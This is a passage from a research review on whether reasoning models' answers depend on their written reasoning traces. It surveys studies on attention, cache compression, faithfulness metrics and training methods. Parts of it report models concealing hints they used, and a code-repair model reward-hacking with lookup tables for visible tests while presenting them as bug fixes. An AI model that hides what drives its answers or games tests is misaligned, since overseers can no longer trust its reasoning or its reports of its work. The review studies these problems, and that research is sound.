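Du and colleagues, however, found that accuracy still fell when they hid the added text from attention. Hidden tokens take no attention weight, so dispersal can't explain the drop. Liu reproduced the result on MMLU, where hiding 30,000 tokens of filler lowered two models' accuracy by 11 to 18 points. But when Liu applied the same masking to the secret-code task, Qwen2.5-1.5B lost 46 points at 32,000 tokens, although the same filler did no harm when the model could attend to it. Hidden tokens still count towards the position numbers, which leaves a long gap unlike any the model was trained on.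 Liu concludes that masking is a poor way to measure the effect of length.

That doesn't rule out an effect of length on reasoning. Liu did not test visible neutral text on MMLU beyond 4,096 tokens. At that length, the neutral text lowered Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy only from 59.1% to 57.5%, but blank space lowered it to 36.0%. *TAEC* (2026) tested a much larger model, Gemini-3.5-Flash, on questions about document pages, keeping the retrieved pages fixed and always including the page with the answer. Adding 16,000 tokens of unrelated text lowered accuracy from 78.8% to 74.8%, and adding 32,000 lowered it to 73.6%.

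Dispersal may also damage the trace before the answer step. Bansal and colleagues hid a one-line bug in code and a faulty entry in a log of bank transactions. Small Qwen3 models found fewer of these errors as the inputs grew. Writing a reasoning trace helped with short inputs but hardly at all with long ones. Bansal and colleagues prove that, within one attention layer, a newly written token can carry no more of a fact's signal than the share of attention it gives to that fact. If the model barely attends to the *Return to Olympus* passage while it reasons, the trace is unlikely to name Malfunkshun. The answer may then depend less on the trace because it is incomplete, even if the model attends heavily to the trace at the answer step.

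The scores clearly matter for using evidence in long inputs. Bansal and colleagues briefly trained Qwen3-4B on each input before it answered, updating only the weights that produce the query vectors, which affect attention only through the scores. This raised its average accuracy by 12.6 and 14.1 points on parts of two long-document benchmarks. But in these experiments, the model always had to attend to evidence in the context, never to a reasoning trace.

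### Heads that link the answer to the trace

*From Reasoning to Answer* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) examines attention to the trace itself in three models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, which DeepSeek had trained on the output of its larger R1 model. In each model, the ten heads with the most attention from the answer to the trace were mostly in the middle layers: 8 to 16 in the Llama-based model, and 14 to 22 and 12 to 20 in the two Qwen-based ones. As the model writes its answer, the attention of these "reasoning-focus heads" moves along the trace roughly in step with it, often from the beginning of a solution to the point where the model stops to check its work.

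Some heads in the early layers also gave the trace a lot of weight, but only because it was long. They spread their attention almost evenly over earlier tokens such as punctuation and prepositions. A perfectly even head would give a 200-token trace 29% of its weight beside 500 other tokens and 4% beside 5,000. Such a head never singled out the trace, even though the drop looks like severe dispersal. The average attention to the trace across all heads could therefore fall sharply while the heads that matter attend to it as much as before.

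Zhang and colleagues tested whether information moves from trace to answer using activation patching, which copies a vector from one run of the model into another to see whether the answer changes. They paired questions such as "Considering sides of pentagon, which is correct: 5 or 6?" with a version about a hexagon. Copying the vector for the deciding number in the trace moved the model up to about halfway towards the other run's answer. The effect of patching the trace faded in the middle layers, just as patching the end of the answer began to have an effect. This is consistent with heads in those layers carrying the number from trace to answer. However, the patches replaced whole vectors, so they could not identify which heads were responsible, and the questions came without passages that might have supplied the number instead.

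A closer parallel comes from models that predict how a user will rate a product. Their prompts contain the user's past ratings and reviews, and their traces end with a judgement of how well the product suits the user. Le, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Efficient Reasoning in LLM-Based Recommender Systems via Model Merging*, scored each head by how much attention it gave from the predicted rating to that judgement, relative to the prompt and the earlier analysis. Disabling the top 5% of heads on this score changed the model's output 4.2 to 5.6 times as much as disabling the same number of random heads. The output therefore depends a good deal on heads that favour the trace over the context. However, disabling a head removes everything it carries, and Le and colleagues didn't vary the amount of context to test whether these heads would attend less to the trace.

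Wrong answers tend to occur when attention is scattered over the reasoning trace. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Answer Tokens Read Reasoning Traces?*, had three people check attention maps for 200 school maths solutions from one of the distilled R1 models. Among the solutions on which all three agreed, attention moved forward through the trace and returned to key steps in 159 of 171 correct solutions, but in only 3 of 26 incorrect ones. In one incorrect solution, the trace reached the right result but was long and full of second thoughts. Attention from the answer tokens spread widely over the trace, and the final answer was wrong.

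If added passages scattered attention in this way, accuracy should fall, but it usually rose in Li and colleagues' experiments. The maths result is only a correlation, and a confused trace could cause both the scattered attention and the wrong answer.

### Attention weight is not influence

Even if passages take attention from the trace, the trace need not lose influence. In *Learning What Matters*, Allchin (2026) compared attention with influence in very small transformers, with 10.7 million parameters, trained to look up stored records. Each input had 32 blocks with one record each. In one task, several records gave different values for the same key, and only the latest was correct. The answer position spread 90% of its attention over 13 to 15 blocks, but masking blocks showed that the answer depended on only 1.4 to 1.6 blocks on average. In every example, the heavily attended blocks included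 at least one outdated record that the answer didn't use.

An answer can also depend on text that gets little attention from the answer position. In another task, one record pointed to a second, which pointed to a third that held the value. Keeping only the three blocks with the most attention from the answer position gave 41% to 98% accuracy, depending on the training run and on how Allchin combined the heads. Keeping the three records in the chain gave at least 99%. The model had combined the early links at earlier positions, so the answer position didn't have to attend to all three records. *A Mechanistic Analysis of In-Context Learning and Out-of-Context Hallucination* (2026) found something similar for questions that need two passages. The answer depended on both, but the final choice depended mainly on the passage with the final fact, which in the Malfunkshun example would be the one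 on *Return to Olympus*.

Attention and influence did match in Allchin's simplest task. When only one record had the right key, the answer position attended most to the correct block in 99% of solved examples. A short trace that plainly states its conclusion may resemble this task, and Li and colleagues found that the final line accounts for most of the trace's effect on the answer. In that case, the trace's influence depends on whether a few tokens in the final line keep enough attention, and the trace's total share of attention is a poor measure of whether they do. The match is weaker in longer traces. *Thought Anchors* (2025) found that sentences with more attention from certain heads tended to have more effect on later sentences, but the correlation was only 0.22.

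In *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) changed attention directly. They took maths problems that three models solved despite an error planted in one reasoning step, then multiplied the attention to that step by 100 at a single layer. Even at the most effective layer, this made only 5% to 25% of the answers wrong. Adding a vector that pushed the step's internal state towards that of influential steps made 14% to 60% of them wrong.

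They also ran the reverse test, which more closely resembles dispersed attention. On problems where the planted error had misled the model, they set attention to the erroneous step to zero at one layer. This corrected 20.5% to 70.6% of the answers, but adding a random vector to the step corrected more in seven of nine comparisons. The model still attended to the step at other layers, so reducing attention at every layer could have a larger effect.

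Adding the influential-step vector also raised attention to the step by 193% on average. Higher attention to a step may therefore be partly a result of the model using it, rather than the cause.

In other experiments, changing a model's attention had a larger effect on its answers. When Kang and colleagues forced the arithmetic model's attention back to its normal pattern, the model followed edited numbers much more often. *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering* (2025) switched models from remembered answers to answers in a passage by increasing attention to the relevant words. That intervention also disabled components that supply remembered facts, so the extra attention alone may not have been enough. Both interventions changed where attention went, whereas dispersal only makes it thinner, so these results don't show how much thinning a model can tolerate.

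### Reducing access to the trace without adding text

If dispersed attention explains the puzzle, making the trace harder to use should make answers depend less on it, even when nothing is added to the context. *Does Accuracy Equal Evidence?* (Ai, He and Guo, 2026) comes close to testing this. As a model generates text, it stores vectors for every earlier token so that later tokens can attend to them. This store, the key-value cache, takes up a lot of memory, so many systems discard some of its entries.

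Ai and colleagues had Qwen3-8B write complete traces, then compressed the cache with different methods before the model answered. The trace's wording stayed the same each time, and the cache kept all the entries for the question. Most methods kept only 256 tokens' worth of entries for the trace. A language model judged whether the reasoning in the output supported the final answer. In a separate test, the researchers inserted a false answer into the trace and counted how many final answers stayed the same.

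The table compares LagKV and SnapKV, which discard entries, with KIVI, which keeps every entry at lower precision. AIME is a maths competition.

| Measure | Full cache | LagKV | SnapKV | KIVI | No trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA: accuracy | 57.7% | 57.9% | 56.7% | 58.8% | 50.3% |
| GPQA: right answers with faulty reasoning | 42.3% | 90.2% | 76.9% | 55.5% | 40.8% |
| GPQA: answers unchanged by the false claim | 95.9% | 81.5% | 82.7% | 92.9% | – |
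| AIME: accuracy | 67.4% | 36.3% | 50.0% | 67.4% | 18.9% |
| AIME: right answers with faulty reasoning | 4.3% | 48.3% | 65.5% | 4.5% | 4.8% |
| AIME: answers unchanged by the false claim | 92.8% | 43.0% | 61.6% | 90.7% | – |

On GPQA, the model kept its accuracy with most of the trace gone from the cache, while the reasoning it gave for its right answers got much worse. But the trace added little accuracy there, since the model scored 50.3% without it. On AIME, where the trace added 48.5 points, every method that discarded cache entries lowered accuracy by at least 17 points. So reduced access to the trace leaves accuracy intact mainly where the trace wasn't contributing much.

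Ai and colleagues call the last measure, the share of unchanged answers, "fidelity" and treat a drop as a loss of faithfulness. A changed answer is evidence of dependence on the trace, though, so a drop in fidelity suggests more dependence. With LagKV, the share of GPQA answers that adopted the inserted false answer rose from 1.6% to 14.1%. But the model with the full cache may have used the rest of the trace to reject the false claim, and Ai and colleagues didn't delete the compressed traces, so total dependence may have risen or fallen. Their results show that a model can stay accurate with reduced access to its trace, but they aren't evidence that its answers then depend on the trace less.

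Discarding entries also differs from dispersal, which leaves every token available but with less weight. KIVI may be a closer comparison because it keeps every token in a degraded form. It did almost no harm on AIME, but on GPQA it raised the share of right answers with faulty reasoning from 42.3% to 55.5%.

### What would settle the matter

A decisive test would change the trace's share of attention at the answer step and leave everything else alone. The tool for this already exists. *&lt;/think&gt; Doesn't Stop Reasoning* (2026) added a constant to the score of a single token, the marker that ends the thinking section, only while the model was writing its answer. Researchers could do the same for every token of the trace. To move the trace's share in a given head from *p* to *q*, the constant is

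b = ln[q / (1 − q)] − ln[p / (1 − p)]

which is −2.3 for a move from 75% to 23%.

In the most informative version, researchers would measure each head's attention to a stored trace with passages present, then have the model answer without the passages, lowering the trace's attention scores until every head gave it the same reduced share. The model would then attend to the trace as little as before, but would have no other source for the answer. If reduced attention alone can stop a model from using its trace, accuracy should fall most of the way to its level with neither trace nor passages. If accuracy hardly changes, a reduction of that size is harmless, and the weaker dependence must come from what the passages contain.

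The opposite adjustment keeps the passages in the context and raises the trace's attention scores to restore its old share. This adjustment needs a conflict test, which would show how many answers switch back to the trace. The stored trace has to stay the same throughout, because *Reasoning Shift* (2026) found that a model writes a different amount of reasoning for the same problem when its context changes.

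Blocking attention completely, which is more common, can't separate the two explanations because it both removes the information in the blocked text and shifts that text's share of attention to everything else, a renormalization described in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026). Some information may also get past the block. *Ask Twice, Look Twice* (2026) stopped the answer position from attending to the question, but the tokens in between had already absorbed some of the question's content and passed it on. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) cut off the reasoning almost completely in a model that reasons in hidden vectors instead of words, lowering accuracy to 3.8% on examples the model had previously solved, but it had to block the markers around the reasoning steps as well as the steps themselves.

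Adjusting the scores avoids the all-or-nothing cut, but the trace's vectors would still carry some information from the passages. The test also requires access to the model's weights, so outside researchers could run it only on open models.

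## Other explanations for the weaker tie

Passages could weaken the tie between trace and answer without drawing attention away from the trace. They might make the question easy enough to answer without a trace, or change what the model writes in it. They might compete with the trace as the model's memory does, or whether the answer follows the trace or the passages might depend on the position and format of each. These explanations could all be true at once, but they differ on which kinds of added text should make answers depend less on the trace, and at which step.

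### An easier question

If the model can answer from the passages alone, deleting the trace will change few answers, however much attention the trace gets. If this explanation is right, only text that helps answer the question should reduce dependence on the trace. Irrelevant text should have no effect, or should increase dependence by making the evidence harder to find. Moving the text should have little effect as long as the model can still find the evidence.

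The results from Li and colleagues fit this explanation well, because the trace improved accuracy less when all the passages were present and more when distractors were added to the gold evidence. But the passages didn't make the trace fully redundant. With all of them present, deleting the trace changed 23.9% of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's answers, while deleting the passages changed 6.9%.

Older evidence compares models instead of contexts. Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, repeated Lanham and colleagues' deletion test on three families of open models and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. Their unfaithfulness score is the share of questions on which a model gives the same answer with and without a trace, so a high score means low dependence. In the Llama 2 family, larger models scored higher. Some very small models also scored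 high, but only because they favoured one letter whatever the question. To correct for this, Bentham and colleagues divided by how often a model without a trace picks the same letter after the options have changed places:

normalized score = (share of answers unchanged by the trace) / (share of letters unchanged by shuffling)

Accuracy then explained 74% of the variation in the score across models and question sets, compared with 2.5% before the correction.

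Some of that correlation comes from the formula. Suppose adding a reasoning trace leaves 90% of answers unchanged in each of two models. The first nearly always picks the same letter, and its choice stays the same 90% of the time when the options are shuffled, so its normalized score is 0.9/0.9 = 1. The second gets every question right without a trace. With four options, shuffling leaves the right answer on its old letter a quarter of the time, so this model's score is 0.9/0.25 = 3.6. The correction removes the effect of favourite letters, but it also raises the unfaithfulness scores of accurate models.

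Bentham and colleagues doubt the score for a different reason. Taken at face value, the score would mean that a model reasons unfaithfully on any task it does well. They suggest that capable models may hold the information from the trace in their weights, and so reach the same answer without writing it out. Their one direct test of difficulty found no effect. Among three sizes of Llama 2, the 13-billion-parameter model depended most on its trace for both two-digit and three-digit addition, although three sizes allow only a coarse comparison.

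Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, found a much clearer effect of difficulty. They took questions that Gemma-2-9B, a small Google model, had answered correctly, corrupted one step of the trace, cut off the rest and let the model continue. The model then answered wrongly in 3.9% of cases on school maths problems (normal accuracy 86.5%), 22.3% on MMLU (74.8%) and 40.9% on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks (57.9%).

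The maths edits changed numbers or operations, while the others inserted misleading claims, so this comparison can't separate the effect of difficulty from that of the type of edit. Within MMLU, where all questions had the same format and type of edit, the rate still ranged from 7.5% for high-school psychology to 53.7% for a subject called "global facts". Jia and Mu attribute nearly all the variation they can explain to difficulty. The type of edit can matter too. On multi-step arithmetic from BIG-Bench Hard, numerical edits led to wrong answers 64.5% of the time, but misleading claims did so in at most 24.2% of cases on a group of three computational tasks that includes multi-step arithmetic. A model is also more likely to answer a hard question wrongly even without the edit.

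Larger models don't always rely less on their traces. *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (2026) found that larger models followed edited steps more than smaller ones did on a task that models can't do without written steps. This fits the easier-question explanation, since a capable model should stop relying on its trace only where it can answer without it.

### Evidence that accuracy and faithfulness are unrelated

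If easier questions weaken the tie, accuracy and dependence should move in opposite directions. Han, Lee and Do (2026), in *RFEval*, found no reliable link between accuracy and their own measure of faithfulness. They tested 12 open reasoning models on seven tasks, from code to legal decisions, by starting the model's thinking with a flawed argument for an answer it had not favoured. Call the normal output *o* and the output after the flawed argument *o′*. The score is

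RF = χ(o) · χ(o′) · κ(o, o′)

where each factor is 0 or 1. χ is 1 if the reasoning and the answer take the same position, or if the output explains why it changed position. κ is 1 if the flawed argument changed the position of the reasoning or the answer. By this standard, 49.7% of cases were unfaithful. With differences between models and between tasks controlled for, the correlation with accuracy was 0.09, with a 95% interval from −0.14 to 0.31.

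That is weaker evidence against the easier-question explanation than it looks. The interval allows a modest link in either direction. The controls remove differences between tasks and between models, which is where both Jia and Mu, and Bentham and colleagues, found their effects. Most of the failures came from inconsistent positions, not from answers that ignored the flawed argument. A model that detects the flaw and corrects it without saying so scores 0, even though it read the trace closely. Han and colleagues think such corrections explain why code and maths scored only 24.2% and 28.1%, compared with 70.2% for legal decisions.

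Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, also found no consistent link with correctness, but a clear one with uncertainty. They work out which steps of a trace logically support the answer, then measure how much the answer depends on the other steps:

U = D₁ / (D₁ + D₂)

D₁ is the information the other steps provide about the answer once the supporting steps are known, and D₂ is the information the supporting steps provide about it. In the Malfunkshun example, a passing remark about Pearl Jam would add to D₁ if it changed the probability of the answer.

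For the largest model tested, wrong answers tended to have slightly lower values of U than right ones on two sets of maths problems, and higher values on multi-hop questions. In every model and dataset, however, U rose with the model's uncertainty about its answer, with rank correlations between 0.33 and 0.80. Added passages tend to make a model more certain, so this could make them appear to improve faithfulness. But part of the correlation is arithmetic, because D₁ can't on average exceed the uncertainty that remains once the supporting steps are known, and so must be small when the answer is almost certain.

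U also differs from trace dependence, because D₁ and D₂ could shrink together and leave U unchanged if passages made the whole trace redundant. Certainty alone doesn't determine U. When Liu and colleagues told the largest model that an expert agreed with its answer, and that it must not mention this, U rose from 3.1% to 5.0% on one set of maths problems and from 2.9% to 6.2% on the other. The endorsement would presumably make the model more certain, if anything.

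*FaithCoT-Bench* (2025), which judges whether individual traces are faithful, found higher rates of unfaithful traces on both very easy and very hard problems. The easier-question explanation accounts for only the easy ones. On very hard problems, the trace may fail to explain the answer because the reasoning itself didn't work.

### A different trace

Passages that are in the context from the start can change the trace before the model gets to the answer step. *Reasoning Shift* measured this with five large models on olympiad maths problems and GPQA. The models solved each problem alone, paired with a second problem, after 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare, or as the second question in a conversation. Traces were shorter than for the problem alone in 29 of the 30 comparisons. The largest drop was on GPQA, where Gemini 3 Flash's traces were 74% shorter when an unrelated question came first.

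Most of the lost text was checking that came after the first candidate answer. On a set of school competition problems, Qwen3-32B normally reached its first candidate answer after 797 tokens and wrote 3,421 tokens in all. With Shakespeare in the context, it reached a candidate after 698 tokens and stopped after 2,375. The text before the candidate shrank by 12% and the text after it by 36%.

To show that the context itself caused this, the researchers removed the last 64 tokens of existing traces and had the model write them again. The model ended its reasoning within those 64 tokens 21% of the time when only the problem came before the trace, and 46% of the time when 16,000 tokens of Shakespeare were added before the same trace. With the added text, it also wrote "wait" about half as often.

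On-topic text also shortened the reasoning. Traces from gpt-oss-120b averaged 11,055 tokens with olympiad lemmas and their proofs, 11,876 with Shakespeare, and 24,180 with neither. The lemmas weren't chosen to help with the specific problems, so passages that contain the answer could have a different effect.

A shorter trace could make the answer depend either more or less on the reasoning. Qwen3-32B's first candidate answer came 23% of the way through its normal traces and 29% of the way through its shorter traces, written after Shakespeare text. An early answering test measures how far through the trace the answer settles, so it could show slightly more dependence in the shorter traces. But a trace with fewer checks is more likely to contain an uncorrected error. If passages in the context correct that error at the answer step, the answer depends less on the trace. *Reasoning Shift* didn't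 delete or edit traces to find out which effect is larger.

The change also came with lower accuracy in 29 of the 30 comparisons, so it can't explain by itself why passages help. The missing text also doesn't explain all of the lost accuracy. A 7-billion-parameter model trained to keep its traces at nearly full length after Shakespeare still dropped from 96.1% to 93.8% accuracy.

Li and colleagues' experiments rule out a changed trace as the cause of the drop they found, because the stored trace stayed the same whether or not the passages were present. A changed trace could still matter in ordinary use, where the same passages affect both the reasoning and the answer. If this explanation is right, added text will change dependence when it is present during the reasoning, whether or not it is relevant, but not when it appears only at the answer step.

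Some effects of irrelevant text occur without a reasoning trace. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) put 10,000 tokens of made-up words before questions and turned reasoning off or set it as low as each model allowed. GPT-5.4's average accuracy on a harder version of MMLU fell by 2.1 points, but its accuracy fell by 26.2 points on the worst-affected tenth of the questions and rose on some others. A model's uncertainty about a question correlated modestly with the size of the change (0.21) and hardly at all with its direction.

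Asking GPT-4.1 for a chain of thought cut its average change per question from 4.3 points to 1.3. If written reasoning stabilizes answers, a context that shortens that reasoning might make them less stable. Researchers comparing long and short contexts therefore need repeated runs to avoid mistaking this instability for a change in how much the answers depend on the reasoning.

### Memory as a competitor

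A model can also recall an answer from its weights. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Retrieval?* ("retrieval" here means recall, not document search), tested the influence of memory and reasoning on multiple-choice questions that each model had answered correctly. To influence the reasoning, they added a sentence to the trace, such as "a reliable expert suggests B". To influence memory, they trained the model to give a particular wrong answer to the question. Both manipulations changed some answers in every model and subject area. When both pointed to the same wrong answer, they were more effective together than either was alone. When they pointed to different wrong answers, some of the model's answers followed the added sentence and others followed the training.

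In an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the attention heads that best predicted the outcome were in layers 12 to 16. Copying the activity of the top 5% of heads from the original model into the model with the false memory restored the original answer 87.2% of the time, compared with 5.3% for random heads. This is strong evidence that those heads carry or control the remembered answer. But the test involved only the false memory, so it doesn't show that the same heads determine whether the model's answer follows a trace or a passage.

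False memories also affected the traces, as the models often wrote reasoning that led to the answer they had memorized. The distilled models did this most. Deleting such a trace might change the answer, even though the answer came from memory. Larger models and those trained by reinforcement learning (rewarded for right answers) resisted both manipulations better. Wang and colleagues take this to mean that reasoning dominates in these models, but a model could also resist a sentence added to its trace because the trace has little effect on its answer.

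*The Reliance Hypothesis* offers some evidence that memory plays a role. It proposes that models rely more on their reasoning when they can't recall the answer, as with factual questions in languages that have little training text. Models did rely on their reasoning more in languages where they were less confident. Within a single language, however, they relied on it no more for less confident answers than for the others. A model's confidence in a particular answer is therefore a poor guide to whether it used its reasoning. This also counts against a simple version of the easier-question explanation.

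Supplied passages could plausibly act as memory does, since both give the answer step a source outside the trace, and the conflict tests show that passages compete with traces. Wang and colleagues supplied no passages, so their experiments can't confirm this. Memory is also available with or without passages, so it can explain a drop in dependence only if the passages help the model recall something. For example, a passage on Andrew Wood might help the model recall Malfunkshun even if it never named the band. If recall explains the drop, such passages should make the trace less necessary for real bands that the model knows about, but not for invented ones.

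Memory probably played only a small part in Li and colleagues' main results, because their models could answer few of the HotpotQA questions without a trace or passages. Memory also doesn't explain the gap between continuation and a separate call. Even when the evidence supported a made-up answer that might contradict what the models knew, switching from continuation to a separate call raised the rate at which gpt-oss-20b and Gemma4-E4B followed the evidence by 45.1 to 59.0 points.

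### Position and format

A model may follow one text over another because of where it appears, or because the format presents it as the model's own thinking or as something the user supplied. Li and colleagues' order experiment is the best evidence for this, since swapping the trace and the passages changed which one the answer followed, even though both texts stayed the same. The easier-question explanation doesn't easily explain that result, because the question was equally hard in both orders unless the order affects how well the model can find the evidence.

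Other work also points to format. Han and colleagues couldn't directly edit the hidden reasoning of commercial models, so they supplied their flawed arguments in a conversation instead. They judged this method less robust because the models often treated the arguments as the user's text rather than their own thinking. Jia and Mu had models continue a corrupted trace because a model asked for the answer in a new turn could work it out again from the question. Li and colleagues also cite an experiment in which researchers swapped an image after a model had reasoned about it. A new user turn could get the model to use the new image, even with the old reasoning still in place.

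A new turn often changes several things at once, including the instruction and whether the model can reason further. In Li and colleagues' comparison, neither set-up allowed further reasoning, and the typical answer was four or five tokens long in both, so extra reasoning or longer answers can't explain the gap. Order mattered less for gpt-oss-20b, which leaves the thinking block and the instruction as possible explanations for that model.

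But position doesn't explain why adding passages made the trace less valuable. The Qwen3 models answered by continuation, with the trace after the passages and just before the answer. The trace stayed in the same place and format when the passages were added back, and its benefit still fell. Position and format seem to determine whether the answer follows the trace or the passages when they disagree. If a study changes the layout whenever it adds evidence, it would be easy to mistake one effect for the other.

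### What each explanation predicts

The table gives the predicted change in trace dependence. "Moved" means that the same texts appear in a different order.

| Explanation | Relevant text added | Irrelevant text added | Text moved | Observed so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dispersed attention | Falls | Falls | Little change | Distractors made the trace more valuable, and order mattered |
| Easier question | Falls | No change or rises | Little change if the evidence stays easy to find | Trace benefit fell with all passages and rose with distractors, but order mattered |
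| Different trace | Changes only if the text is there during reasoning | Same as for relevant text | Changes only if the move comes before reasoning | Traces got shorter with either kind of text; effect on dependence unmeasured |
| Memory | Falls if the text prompts recall | Little change | Little change | False memories changed answers; untested with passages |
| Position and format | No change if the trace keeps its place | No change if the trace keeps its place | Changes | Order changed which text won conflicts, but trace benefit fell without any move |

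## Training methods that make answers depend on the trace, and their cost in accuracy

Developers usually train reasoning models with reinforcement learning that rewards a correct final answer. The reward is the same whether the model got the answer from its trace or straight from the context, so nothing in this training keeps the answer dependent on the trace. The trade-off between accuracy and dependence on the trace may therefore result partly from what developers reward.

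In principle, a model could keep its accuracy without the direct route. In the earlier 100-question example, the trace was right on 70 questions, and using the passages at the answer step raised the score to 84. The model also has the passages while it writes the trace, so it could make the same corrections there. If it did, it would still score 84 by always repeating the trace's answer.

Rewarding only right answers seems to make a model's answers depend less on the trace. In *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution*, Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B this way and tested it on four reasoning benchmarks. Mean accuracy rose from 51.3% to 54.0%, but scores on the early answering and added-mistake tests, which measure this dependence, fell on all four. Training can therefore raise accuracy and weaken dependence even when the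 context stays the same.

### Four changes to the training update

Jia and colleagues tried to weaken the direct route during training while leaving the finished model's access to the prompt intact. In each round of their training, the model writes several responses to a prompt and a program scores them. An update to the weights then makes the responses that beat their group's average more likely and the others less likely. The update takes two passes over each response: a forward pass to compute the probability of every token, and a backward pass to compute the gradients that adjust the weights. All four methods keep the usual responses and rewards and change only the update:

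1. Update Mask stops the answer from attending to the prompt in the forward pass. It sets the attention score between every answer token and every prompt token to −∞, which makes the attention weight 0. One drawback is that the model then computes its answers differently from when it wrote them.
2. Gradient Mask leaves the forward pass alone and blocks only the gradient along those same attention links. The answer can still draw on the prompt, but the update can't directly strengthen that link.
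3. CoT Gradient lets the weights learn only from trace positions. Where a layer multiplies its inputs X by weights W, the method computes Y = (X ⊙ m)W + (X ⊙ (1 − m))sg(W) + b. Here m is 1 for trace tokens and 0 for all others, and sg tells the backward pass to treat W as fixed. The output Y is the same as usual. The answer still affects learning, but only through the trace tokens it attended to.
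4. FACT shifts the prompt's vectors slightly in the direction that makes the loss worse, δ = ε · sign(∇L), and computes the update with the shifted vectors. The words of the trace stay the same, so the trace becomes a steadier source for the answer than the prompt.

In the first task, Gemma3-1B, a very small Google model, solved multiplication and division problems. Each prompt mentioned a Stanford professor's guess, which was right 75% of the time, so a model could score about 75% by copying it. Under standard training, the model followed wrong guesses more and more often, but its traces seldom contained the guessed number. All four methods made the number appear much more often. Overall accuracy was near 75% with standard training and most of the methods, and CoT Gradient produced substantially more correct answers on questions where the guess was wrong. Counting how often the guessed number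 appears can overstate how often the model discloses using the guess, because a trace that works out the right answer will contain a right guess even if the model didn't use it.

A second test came closer to measuring trace dependence. Jia and colleagues altered the guessed number either in the prompt or in the trace, then compared how far each change shifted the answer's probabilities:

(KL_trace − KL_prompt) / (KL_trace + KL_prompt)

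The score is 1 if only the change to the trace affects the answer and −1 if only the change to the prompt does. It became increasingly negative under standard training, but stayed near or above zero with CoT Gradient and the two masks. FACT improved it less consistently. A score near zero means the prompt still had about as much influence as the trace, so the model could still answer directly from the prompt.

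In the second task, Gemma3 models with 4 and 12 billion parameters had to repair faulty programs. The prompt included some of the tests, and the reward depended only on passing those. A model could cheat by writing a lookup table with the expected output for each visible test. None of the methods stopped this cheating. With every method, the 4-billion-parameter model eventually passed nearly all the visible tests but only about 32% of the hidden ones, and it used more lookup tables as training went on.

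CoT Gradient, Update Mask and FACT made the lookup table appear in the trace much more often. Traces from Gradient Mask, like those from standard training, almost never revealed it. Even when the table appears in the trace, the model may not describe it as cheating. In one example, the model identifies real bugs in its trace and then presents the lookup table as a corrected version, so a reader would have to inspect the code to notice.

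For the third task, Jia and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on maths problems without hints. They tried only CoT Gradient, because the computing resources needed for the masks grow with the square of the text's length. Its accuracy matched that of standard training throughout. When they added wrong hints to the test problems, both versions of the model followed them about equally often, so CoT Gradient didn't make the model more robust. But when the model followed a hint, it became less likely to disclose the hint over the course of standard training, and this decline didn't occur with CoT Gradient. The entropy and gradient measures also suggested that answers depended more on the trace with CoT Gradient.

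The maths result is the best evidence from these experiments that stronger dependence need not reduce accuracy, but it comes from one model and relies on indirect measures of dependence. None of the three tasks supplied passages that could correct a wrong trace, so a model trained this way might do equally well on maths and still lose the accuracy that passages add at the answer step. FACT's gradient scores are weaker evidence than the others because FACT trains the model to tolerate small changes to the prompt's vectors, and Grad-DE measures sensitivity to such changes.

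### Having other models finish the trace

Sivakumaran and colleagues changed the reward instead of the update. Their method, REMUL, starts from the idea that other models should be able to follow a faithful trace to the same answer:

1. The model in training, called the speaker, writes a trace and an answer.
2. The training program keeps the first 25%, 50% or 75% of the trace's lines.
3. Three listener models receive the question and each partial trace, continue the reasoning and give their own answers.
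4. The speaker earns a point for each listener answer that matches its own, up to nine, whether or not the answer is right.

The listeners see the question, so they may reach the speaker's answer without using its trace. The reward can therefore favour both clear reasoning and answers that other models would give anyway. But it doesn't simply train the model to pass the early answering test, because a trace that revealed its answer in the first few lines would get a high reward and a low score on that test.

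The table gives averages over the four benchmarks for Qwen3-14B. Disclosure is the share of hint-changed answers for which the output mentions the hint.

| Training | Accuracy | Disclosure | Early answering | Added mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 51.3% | 65.9% | 0.43 | 0.70 |
| Right answers only | 54.0% | 63.6% | 0.39 | 0.68 |
| Listener agreement only | 48.1% | 69.9% | 0.48 | 0.74 |
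| Agreement and right answers in one reward | 49.8% | 63.7% | 0.43 | 0.70 |
| Hint disclosure only | 46.4% | 78.4% | 0.39 | 0.67 |
| REMUL | 53.0% | 68.4% | 0.46 | 0.73 |

Rewarding listener agreement alone increased dependence on the trace but lowered accuracy by 3.2 points. Adding a reward for right answers left both accuracy and disclosure below their starting levels and hardly changed the dependence scores. During training, the agreement part of the reward still rose slowly, while the correctness part stagnated.

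Sivakumaran and colleagues conclude that the two rewards conflict. They describe the combined reward as weighting the two equally, but their formula gives up to nine points for agreement and only three for a right answer. A different weighting might have worked better.

REMUL trains for agreement and accuracy separately. It first rewards agreement alone, then fine-tunes the model on correct answers, counting only the answer tokens in the loss. This raised accuracy above its original level and kept most of the gain in dependence. The second stage is almost the reverse of CoT Gradient, since the model learns from the answer tokens and not from the trace. This could teach the model to answer correctly after a bad trace without stating the correction, which might be why both dependence scores fell slightly.

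The improvements are modest, and some rest on very few cases. On the smallest changed-answer sample, disclosure rose from 56.7% (34 of 60 answers) to 59.3% (35 of 59). REMUL also made the model slightly more likely to adopt a user's suggested answer, from 38.6% of cases to 41.8%. Sivakumaran and colleagues base the early answering score on accuracy at each cut, so getting more questions wrong can raise it. That could inflate the result for agreement alone, but not for REMUL, whose accuracy rose.

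Training on the same kind of question as the test brought back part of the trade-off. When REMUL used training questions from FOLIO, one of the four benchmarks, accuracy on FOLIO was 83.0%, compared with 77.3% after the usual training. But the early answering score was 0.29, close to the 0.28 before any training and below the 0.33 after the usual training. This fits the easier-question explanation, because a model that has practised a type of question may rely less on writing out its reasoning.

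### Training a model to disclose

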